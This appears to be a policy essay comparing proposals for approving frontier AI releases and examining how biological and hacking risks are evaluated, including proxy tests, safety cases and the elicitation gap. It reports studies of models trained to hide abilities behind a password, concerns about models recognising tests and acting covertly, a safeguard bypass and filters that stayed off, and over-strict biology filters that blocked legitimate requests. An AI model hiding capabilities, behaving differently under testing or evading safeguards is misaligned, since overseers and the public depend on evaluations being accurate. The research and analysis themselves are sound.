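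Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill in mid-September. A few days earlier, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said that the industry should slow down. But the Associated Press canvassed Congress and found no timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told the agency, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) adds that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Australia's government is also planning legislation.

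### The proposals compared

The proposals differ most in what happens when evidence is missing and when it is bad.

| Proposal | Who produces the evidence? | Who reads it? | What if it is missing? | What if it is unfavourable? | What if nobody reviews it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public and state officials, once it is published | A fine | Release can go ahead | Release goes ahead |
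| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department, using the developer's materials | The Energy Department | A developer that withholds materials may not release | Release can go ahead | Unclear; release probably goes ahead |
| OpenAI | CAISI and the developer | CAISI, then the public | The developer must wait for CAISI, up to the deadline | CAISI recommends fixes; the developer decides | Release goes ahead |
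| Anthropic | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency and the public | Fines; a ban on further releases | The same, plus limits on existing models in extreme cases | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, plus an IVO if it is very large | The Commerce Department and the public | Fines; possibly a court order | The Secretary can suspend the model if the risk is imminent and catastrophic | Release goes ahead |
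| Sexton (Third Way) | The developer and an independent reviewer | CAISI or an IVO | The model stays unreleased | The model stays unreleased | Not specified |

### A release without a proper biological test

Suppose a developer big enough to meet every threshold wants to release a model next week. To test it for biological risks, staff spent one afternoon asking for a few dangerous recipes, which the model refused to give. No virologist has worked with the model, and nobody has tested it without its safeguards. It may be harmless, or it may be able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

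In California the company could release the model and publish an honest account of that afternoon's tests. If its framework had promised more thorough tests, it could owe up to $1 million for breaking its own rules, a small sum compared with the revenue from a new flagship model.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department access to the model, and the department's experts might run the missing tests. But on the most natural reading of the bill, the company could release the model during the testing.

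OpenAI's plan does better if CAISI has biologists available. They would run their own tests before release, and the company would have to publish their findings. If CAISI was too busy to meet its deadline, the model would reach the public without an adequate biological test by anyone. The plan therefore fails when the government knows least, although it would be obvious that the evaluation had not happened.

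Under Anthropic's framework, the inadequate test would probably be a violation. The agency could fine the company and seek to bar its next model, but this would not reliably stop the current release. The threat is still serious for a company that plans to release several models a year, and it might well prevent inadequate testing.

To issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must determine that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and must show adequate evidence for this in a hearing. But nobody has that evidence, because nobody did the test. The EPA had the same problem under the 1976 chemicals law.

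A second developer with an identical model might test it properly and find real danger. Its IVO would see the results, and the Secretary would have grounds for an order. That developer could lose its product for months while the first, which had been careless, sold the same model.

The bill may offer another way to stop a release. Large developers must follow their own frameworks, and the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for those frameworks. A regulation could require every framework to include a proper biological evaluation before release. If a developer skipped the evaluation, the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply, and a judge might block the release until the evaluation was done. This would depend on regulations that nobody has written yet, and on officials noticing the missing evaluation before release. Still, it would be a much better basis for action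 than the emergency power, because the government would only have to prove that the evaluation was missing.

Only Third Way's plan would clearly keep the model off the market. With so little evidence, a reviewer could not say the model was safe, and the company would have to go back and test it.

### What counts as acceptable risk?

Any proposal that lets someone judge a bad result needs a standard, and the existing standards are vague. Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits but might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of disaster at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model. Another who puts it at 10% would calculate an expected loss of $100 billion and fail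 it. Both could be competent, and there may be no data to settle which is right. Passing the model at 1% is also disturbing, since many people would not accept that chance of a trillion-dollar disaster for benefits that go largely to others.

Anthropic's "significant risk" and Third Way's "safe to release" are no more precise. Defenders of the proposals can answer that laws often start with broad terms and leave the details to regulators. REACH authorisation also weighs benefits against risks, and the FDA does something similar with medicines. But frontier models have no equivalent of drug trial data, so estimates of their benefits and risks are mostly guesses.

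A standard for the evidence is easier to set than a standard for the risk. Officials could specify today how long evaluators must have with a model, what access they need and which dangers they must examine. They could often tell whether a company had complied without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The first three triggers in Anthropic's list are standards for evidence, and I expect they would cause fewer disputes than the fourth.

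### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

A developer would choose and pay its IVO, so an IVO that wants to keep a client would have a reason to be lenient. Sexton warns that badly designed IVOs could become rubber stamps. The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, which would remove a reason to be strict.

The bill includes several safeguards against this. Each IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had found the problem and the company had ignored its advice. This should worry an IVO with several clients, since it could lose all of them over one failure. The threat is weaker for risks that may take years to appear, because the IVO collects its fees in the meantime.

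There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way assessors are paid matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

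Anthropic suggests similar reforms: a common industry fund, official ratings for evaluators, and random assignment of the best ones in high-stakes cases. The FRONTIER Act requires none of these, though its conflict-of-interest rules might allow some. The reforms may help less here because AI assessors mostly don't have a number to measure and a clear limit to compare it with, as pollution auditors did. Random assignment would also be hard if only two or three assessors were qualified. But adding a central fund to the bill would be simple, and the Gujarat result is a strong reason to do it.

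### Political misuse

The suspension of Fable 5 makes it hard to dismiss the fear that a government would use a power to block releases against companies it disliked. Sexton reports that the suspension began when another company bypassed the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier testing. The memo raises the question of whether the administration, which had quarrelled with Anthropic over military work, would have treated OpenAI the same way. Officials never explained their decision, so there is no public answer.

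OpenAI proposes giving nobody the power to block a release. Its plan would still leave the government free to use export controls, as it did in June, when it also had no statutory power to block one.

The FRONTIER Act tries to close this gap. Emergency orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give reasons, tell Congress within three days and publish final orders. Under the Act, if officials had acted against Fable 5 for fear of imminent catastrophe, the developer could have asked a court to declare their directive unenforceable. But officials who cited a lesser security concern could still use export controls.

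The bill also leaves the final decision to one political appointee. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, but may ignore the advice. A company can ask for a hearing, which the Secretary's own department would run. No court could hear an ordinary challenge before a final order, so a company could lose up to 45 days of sales to a provisional order that should never have been issued.

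Anthropic suggests tighter limits. The agency might have to sue for any remedy, with a fast track for emergencies, and it could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike. Under these limits, the agency could do nothing if secret intelligence showed a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed. If Congress finds that unacceptable, it could let the agency act on its own evidence in an emergency but require a judge to confirm the order within days.

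### Would a licence to release be a prior restraint?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official permission before they speak. If releasing a model is speech, the First Amendment may bar even a sensible approval system.

Some US courts have treated software as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require an export licence to publish encryption source code, because programmers use code to express ideas to each other. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the decision never became settled law. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the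 program did and not what it expressed.

The reasoning in *Corley* would help a government that wanted to hold back a model because the model could break into computers on its own. It fits biological risk less well, because a model that explains how to grow a pathogen does harm through information that a person reads and acts on, which is closer to ordinary speech. A requirement like China's, which tests a model's political opinions, would almost certainly fail a First Amendment challenge.

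The constitutional defence may also depend on the form of release. Publishing model weights resembles publishing source code, while selling access to a model on the company's own servers looks more like running a service. Open-weight developers may therefore have the best defence, even though their releases are the ones a later order cannot undo.

Disclosure rules carry less legal risk but can still be challenged. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer might raise the same objection to publishing its opinion of how dangerous its product is. A duty to publish test results, which are facts about a product, should be easier to defend.

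If courts did treat approval as a restraint on speech, its procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films, holding that a censor who wants to block a film must decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue would come close to meeting these conditions. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not, because they take effect at once and the company would have to sue to challenge them. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Companies could, however, bring constitutional claims without waiting for a final order, so a court might have to rule on the constitutional question the first time a Secretary used the power.

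*Freedman* also limits how strict the default rule missing from Third Way's proposal could be. Blocking a model until an overworked reviewer finishes reviewing it is the kind of open-ended restraint the Supreme Court rejected. A short deadline, after which the government must go to court or let the release proceed, would be legally safer. The reviewer would then need enough staff to finish on time and enough evidence from the developer to support the government's case in court.

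## Can a fixed set of tests cover a general-purpose model?

A law that requires evidence before release must specify which evidence. REACH's annexes list the studies a company must provide for a chemical at each tonnage. The EU's code of practice for AI names four risks that developers must always examine, but it does not prescribe particular tests, partly because a general-purpose model is much harder to test than a chemical.

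### How a model differs from a chemical

A chemical is the same substance wherever and whenever it is made. Benzene made in Rotterdam matches benzene made in Shanghai, apart from impurities, and a sound study from the 1980s is still useful. Toxicologists look for a fairly settled list of effects, called endpoints, such as skin irritation, cancer and harm to unborn children. For many endpoints they can draw a dose-response curve, which shows how the effect grows with the dose. If rats show no effect at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, a regulator might divide by 100 and set a limit for people of 1 milligram per kilogram a day. The division allows for differences between rats and people and among people.

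An AI model's name may not identify which version was tested. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that testers had used two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so some of the people who disagreed about the model were talking about different versions. The early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better.

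A model's hazards also depend on the tools around it. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at the think tank RAND tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate specialist biology software. The agents managed the first steps, which could make such software easier for non-experts to misuse. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents could help experts test far more designs and help people remove the safeguards from biology software. Publishing a new biology program may therefore make an existing model more dangerous, even if the model hasn't changed.

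The effect of an answer also depends on the user, because a virologist will notice a wrong answer that a beginner would follow. Nor is there an equivalent of a drug's dose-response curve, since one correct answer at the right moment may do more harm than many mediocre ones.

Chemicals are also hard to cover with a fixed set of tests. Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. More than forty years later, in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, a harm that nobody had thought to test for. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after exposure. REACH registers substances one at a time, although people encounter them in mixtures. Customers also find uses that the manufacturer never planned for.

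The difference is therefore one of degree, but it is large. Regulators can add a newly discovered endpoint to the chemical list and expect the list to remain adequate for years. Users decide what to do with a general-purpose model, so they start using it in unforeseen ways the day it is released.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Evaluations produce evidence about what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold. A good result on one of these questions usually doesn't settle the others.

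For example, Anthropic released two products in June that are the same underlying model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for everyone, and its safeguards passed requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with those safeguards lifted in some areas, so a criminal could get far more help from it than from Fable. A successful test of Fable's filters also wouldn't show what a thief could do after stealing the model's weights.

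Suppose a model went through months of tests without lying to its users or sabotaging their work. Those results would be reassuring about loss of control, but they would give a regulator little evidence about misuse, because an honest and obedient model may also help a criminal who tells it a plausible story.

Test results also go out of date at different times. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The old capability results still applied, but any earlier measurement of the biology safeguards needed repeating.

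Safeguards can also fail in places where nobody is testing them. Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological-weapons filters had not run on traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious finding in the company's report. A test of how well the filters recognise dangerous requests could not have revealed that they were off for some users.

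The one exception is a dangerous task that the model clearly cannot do. Its safeguards against helping with that task then matter much less, and a simple capability test can be enough, at least until the model or its tools improve.

### How developers test for biological risk

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 describes tests for two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. At the higher level, it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

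In the automated tests for the lower level, the model has to plan how someone would obtain a virus, answer virology questions that include images, and design DNA orders that would get past a supplier's safety screening. For the higher level, the model works on design problems in molecular biology, and Anthropic compares its performance on one of them with that of 57 skilled people.

Human experts also work with the model and score its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few specialists could provide). The biologists' median score for Mythos 5.1 was 2, which roughly means that it saves an expert meaningful time. On chemistry, two experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With disagreement this wide, the score depends heavily on which experts the developer invites.

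In a separate exercise, teams of biologists and specialists in AI use planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. All five biologists had doctorates, and only some were experts in plant disease. Those experts' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the other teams' plans. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

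Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the higher level. The model rarely produced original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees with the conclusion but questions its basis. It suggests that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and criticises Anthropic for not disclosing any independent assessment of this risk.

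### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on some tests. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that combine biology and software, the leading models match or exceed human experts. But most of these tasks are done on a computer, and a beginner who wants to make a virus also has to keep cells alive and use a pipette.

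*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. It is the largest public trial of this question and still appears to be the most recent one in a physical laboratory with published results. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters, so filters cannot explain a poor result.

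The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

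Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A regulator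 could read this as anything from slight hindrance to substantial help.

It is also uncertain whether the result applies to newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right DNA pieces for the assembly task, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

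The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count. Many participants failed after getting bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. But the 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. Still, the finding weakens the reassuring explanation that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

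Results from computer-based tests look quite different. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 2025 models might therefore have been rated dangerous under a rule that specified only computer tests, but cleared under one that specified only laboratory trials.

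In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection relied on a trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model helps novices materially. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but it cannot show that both are harmless unless the plans were plainly poor. Reflection also acknowledges that its sample was small and contained a significant outlier.

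Some critics think these studies test the wrong people. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that LLMs will help experts sooner than novices, and that help for experts matters more for the worst outcomes. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute that hands-on skill is much of a barrier, citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. That case shows that a determined person can do it, but it doesn't show how many others could.

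### Testing for hacking

Hacking is easier to test because a computer can immediately check whether an attack worked. Testers ask models to find hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system, turn a known flaw into a working attack, or break into a simulated company network step by step.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen such benchmarks into one index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI found a clear jump in that ability.

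It was harder to tell whether Mythos was also much better at *finding* flaws, because the best models already scored close to the maximum on every public benchmark for finding them in source code. Epoch AI looked at real discoveries instead. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software.

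Saturation also hid a difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos in exploit capability. Both scored near the top of some early benchmarks, and the gap appeared only when researchers released harder ones. A 2025 law that named the early benchmarks would have treated the two models as equally capable.

Tests on simulated networks have a different limitation. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, but the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

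### When a model passes every test

Many dangerous-capability tests are proxies. Testers can't ask a model to help release a real pathogen, so they give it an easier task that any model capable of the dangerous one should also be able to do. A model that fails the easier task probably can't do the dangerous one, but a model that passes may not be able to either.

Suppose one new model in five could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and all of those models pass a virology test. At first, only 10% of the harmless models pass. The test then rules out danger for the 72 models in every 100 that fail, and a model that passes has a 71% chance of being dangerous. A few years later, 95% of the harmless models pass too. Now only four models in 100 fail, and a model that passes has a 21% chance of being dangerous, barely more than the 20% chance before the test.

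Anthropic reached this position on biology in May 2025. It later explained that it had given Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could no longer use its tests to confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons, though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. In September 2026, the company judged in retrospect that Opus 4 had been well below the point of helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. In a report quoted by the Florida radio station WDBO, it wrote that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain".

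The system card for Mythos 5.1 takes the same approach to known weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model has the dangerous capability, so it assumes the model does. It relies on filters, checks on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the weights. The card concludes that the risk is low but not negligible.

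The problem extends beyond biology. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its risk assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

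Developers have adjusted their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, accepts that the company cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Reflection used its small trial to judge how much risk Beam would add to the risk Kimi K3 already posed. Anthropic's policy also allows a comparison with rivals' models, but the company's board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision to go ahead in which that comparison plays a major role.

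Such comparisons make sense for a single company, since withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally dangerous one. As a legal standard, they would be risky. If every developer only has to show that its model is not much more dangerous than the last one released, small increases in danger could add up to a large one across the industry.

Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, the most important evidence is about its safeguards. REACH authorisation also starts from an accepted hazard, but nobody tries to get around the gloves and ventilation that limit exposure to a chemical. Attackers adapt to a model's filters, so a test of those filters becomes less informative over time. The dispute over Fable 5 also showed how far experts can disagree about what a single bypass means.

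### Would a short list of catastrophic risks be enough?

Limiting the rule to a few catastrophic risks is one way to make the problem manageable. Nobody would have to test a model for everything that millions of users might do with it, and regulators could hire experts in the chosen subjects. The limit would also exclude political opinions and other content that China's tests cover.

However, even a short list of risks requires many tests. "Biological weapons" covers beginners and experts, known and new agents, and every tool a model might use. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and examined only one combination of these. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* observes that long studies do not fit hectic release schedules and recommends running them separately, ideally every six months, to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still a good guide.

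A list can also leave out something important. The policy Anthropic put into effect in July sets thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. It sets none for hacking, although the company had restricted Mythos Preview three months earlier because of hacking. Anthropic tests for hacking outside this policy, and its legislative proposal includes it. But a law with the same four thresholds would have required no evidence about the danger that worried officials most in 2026. Whoever writes the list needs a quick way to add to it.

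### Would a safety case do better than a list of tests?

In a safety case, the developer has to connect its evidence about capability, behaviour and safeguards in one argument, so a reader can see which step is weak. If a test is saturated and no longer informative, the developer can use other evidence instead.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to this on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. It makes eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons less formally.

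Because the developer writes its own safety case, an outsider should review it critically. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report which argued that the risk from automated research was very low, and had access to some unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review showed that a careful outsider could find serious faults in a leading developer's reasoning, though it did not show that the risk was high. This is a strong argument for having outsiders review safety cases.

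The review had no power to delay anything. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another senior official normally decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate, and a full outside review is required only in limited circumstances. According to the same document, third parties should ideally decide which developers' arguments are good enough, which would amount to an approval requirement if written into law.

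A safety case is also harder to enforce than a required test, because competent reviewers may disagree about whether its argument is strong. A law could reduce this problem by requiring a few named tests in addition to the safety case. The tests would stop a developer from leaving out inconvenient evidence, and the developer would still have to explain in the safety case what the tests missed.

### Should the law presume that a model is dangerous?

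The strictest reply is to treat every sufficiently capable model as dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. This removes the advantage of not testing, since an untested model would get the same treatment as one with alarming results. Anthropic already takes this approach for known biological weapons.

It may be impossible for developers to prove that a model is harmless once it passes the proxy tests. Only long and expensive studies could show this, and even the 153-person trial could not rule out a doubling of success. A presumption that developers can never rebut is in effect a permanent rule for all models above a certain level, so the legal consequence attached to it is what matters.

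If the presumption leads to a ban, the law would keep many harmless models off the market. A duty to have strong safeguards would do much less harm, though some people would still lose out. Anthropic's large cut in Fable 5's biology blocks suggests that the original filters had turned away many legitimate researchers. GovAI advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly to gain experience, and a presumption would push every developer to build them early.

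The developer of a hosted model could meet the condition with evidence that its filters and account checks work, without establishing what the model could do if misused. The developer of an open-weight model could not rely on such safeguards and would have to prove that the model lacks the dangerous capability, which saturated tests can no longer do.

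## How much does a test that finds no danger prove?

One success shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a failure shows only that it did not manage the task with the prompts, tools and time it had. Somebody may later give it better prompts and tools or more time, so a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If release depended on evaluation evidence, most of the files submitted would probably contain no alarming results, so officials would need a way to judge how far the model's real ability might exceed its score.

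### How a score can rise after release

A model can do better in a second test without any change to its parameters. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists several ways to achieve this. Both testers and users can prompt the model to plan or to split a task into steps. They can also give it a command line or internet access, have it write several answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise each other's work.

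Fine-tuning does change a model's parameters, but it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training in an early survey of methods for improving trained models. The survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), also estimated how much training compute would have produced the same improvement as each method. Most methods were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than 20-fold. Developers have since built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models, so these figures are a poor guide to how much is left to gain today.

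### Two calculations

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. The chance that ten test attempts all fail is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If 100 users each try once after release, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Testers would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success.

The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they may not be. A model that lacks essential information will fail however often people ask. The user also has to recognise a success. A hacker usually knows at once when an attack has worked, but a beginner with 100 sets of instructions for growing a virus, only one of them correct, might never find out which.

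The second calculation shows how much a clean result should change an official's mind. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 comparable models have a dangerous capability, and that the test wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the test detects 70% of the dangerous models, it misses 90 of them and clears 665 of the 700 harmless ones. About 12% of the 755 models with a clean result are therefore dangerous. If the test detects 95% of the dangerous models, it misses only 15, and about 2% of the models with a clean result are dangerous.

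Poor elicitation lowers the detection rate. If that rate fell to 30%, about 24% of the models with a clean result would be dangerous, not much below the 30% officials assumed before the test.

Nobody can measure the detection rate directly for frontier models, because that would require models already known to be dangerous. Researchers can build a substitute by giving a model an ability and hiding it. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained models to conceal an ability unless the user entered a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Better prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the models that hid it most robustly. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever possible. Their results may not carry over to abilities that a frontier model acquired by itself and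 that no one has yet tried to elicit, but they show that a whole family of methods can miss an ability that another method finds.

### How large is the gap?

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a model shows in a test and what it would show if testers put in more effort. Recent measurements of this gap have mostly varied the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model can read and write. A low limit may stop the model before it finishes a long task.

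AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study done with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. The samples were too small to give precise success rates, but large enough to show the effect.

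AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gap as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it can complete with a given probability, here 80%. For the best models, the estimated horizon on hacking tasks rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is a rough extrapolation because, according to AISI, the longest task in the set would take a person 12 hours. But one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, which is well within the range of the tasks.

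Long tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit first hides a model's ability to do the hardest tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for a week's work. The Last Ones, an exercise in attacking a simulated network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

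The gap is much smaller in some other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside hacking. Each model made ten long runs at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five of the runs, the researchers told it whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above the highest that published evaluations typically use.

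| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

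Models varied widely around these averages, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means between one and two more problems solved. The two software benchmarks started from limits that were already high. When AISI started from one million tokens instead, raising the limit to 10 million improved performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench is better evidence that extra tokens can be useless, because raising the limit to more than 600 times the usual one barely changed the results.

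A likely explanation is that extra effort helps most when a model can check its own work. It can run a program or test an attack, see that it failed, and try something else. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. Even the 9.3 points overstate what an ordinary user would gain, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer in the run was correct, and a user may not be able to tell which one that is.

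It would be risky to conclude from HealthBench that biological tests have only a small gap. A beginner planning to grow a virus may get little feedback, but a trained biologist could tell the model what went wrong in the lab and ask again. None of the five benchmarks measures that kind of cooperation.

The strongest evidence for a small gap comes from METR, which measures models with its own scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. Critics suspected that commercial scaffolds would do better because developers had spent far more effort on them. METR (2026) therefore compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code, using Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and with Codex, using OpenAI's GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR resampled the data many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in only 14.5%. METR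 also quadrupled the token limit to 32 million for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and its preliminary estimate barely changed.

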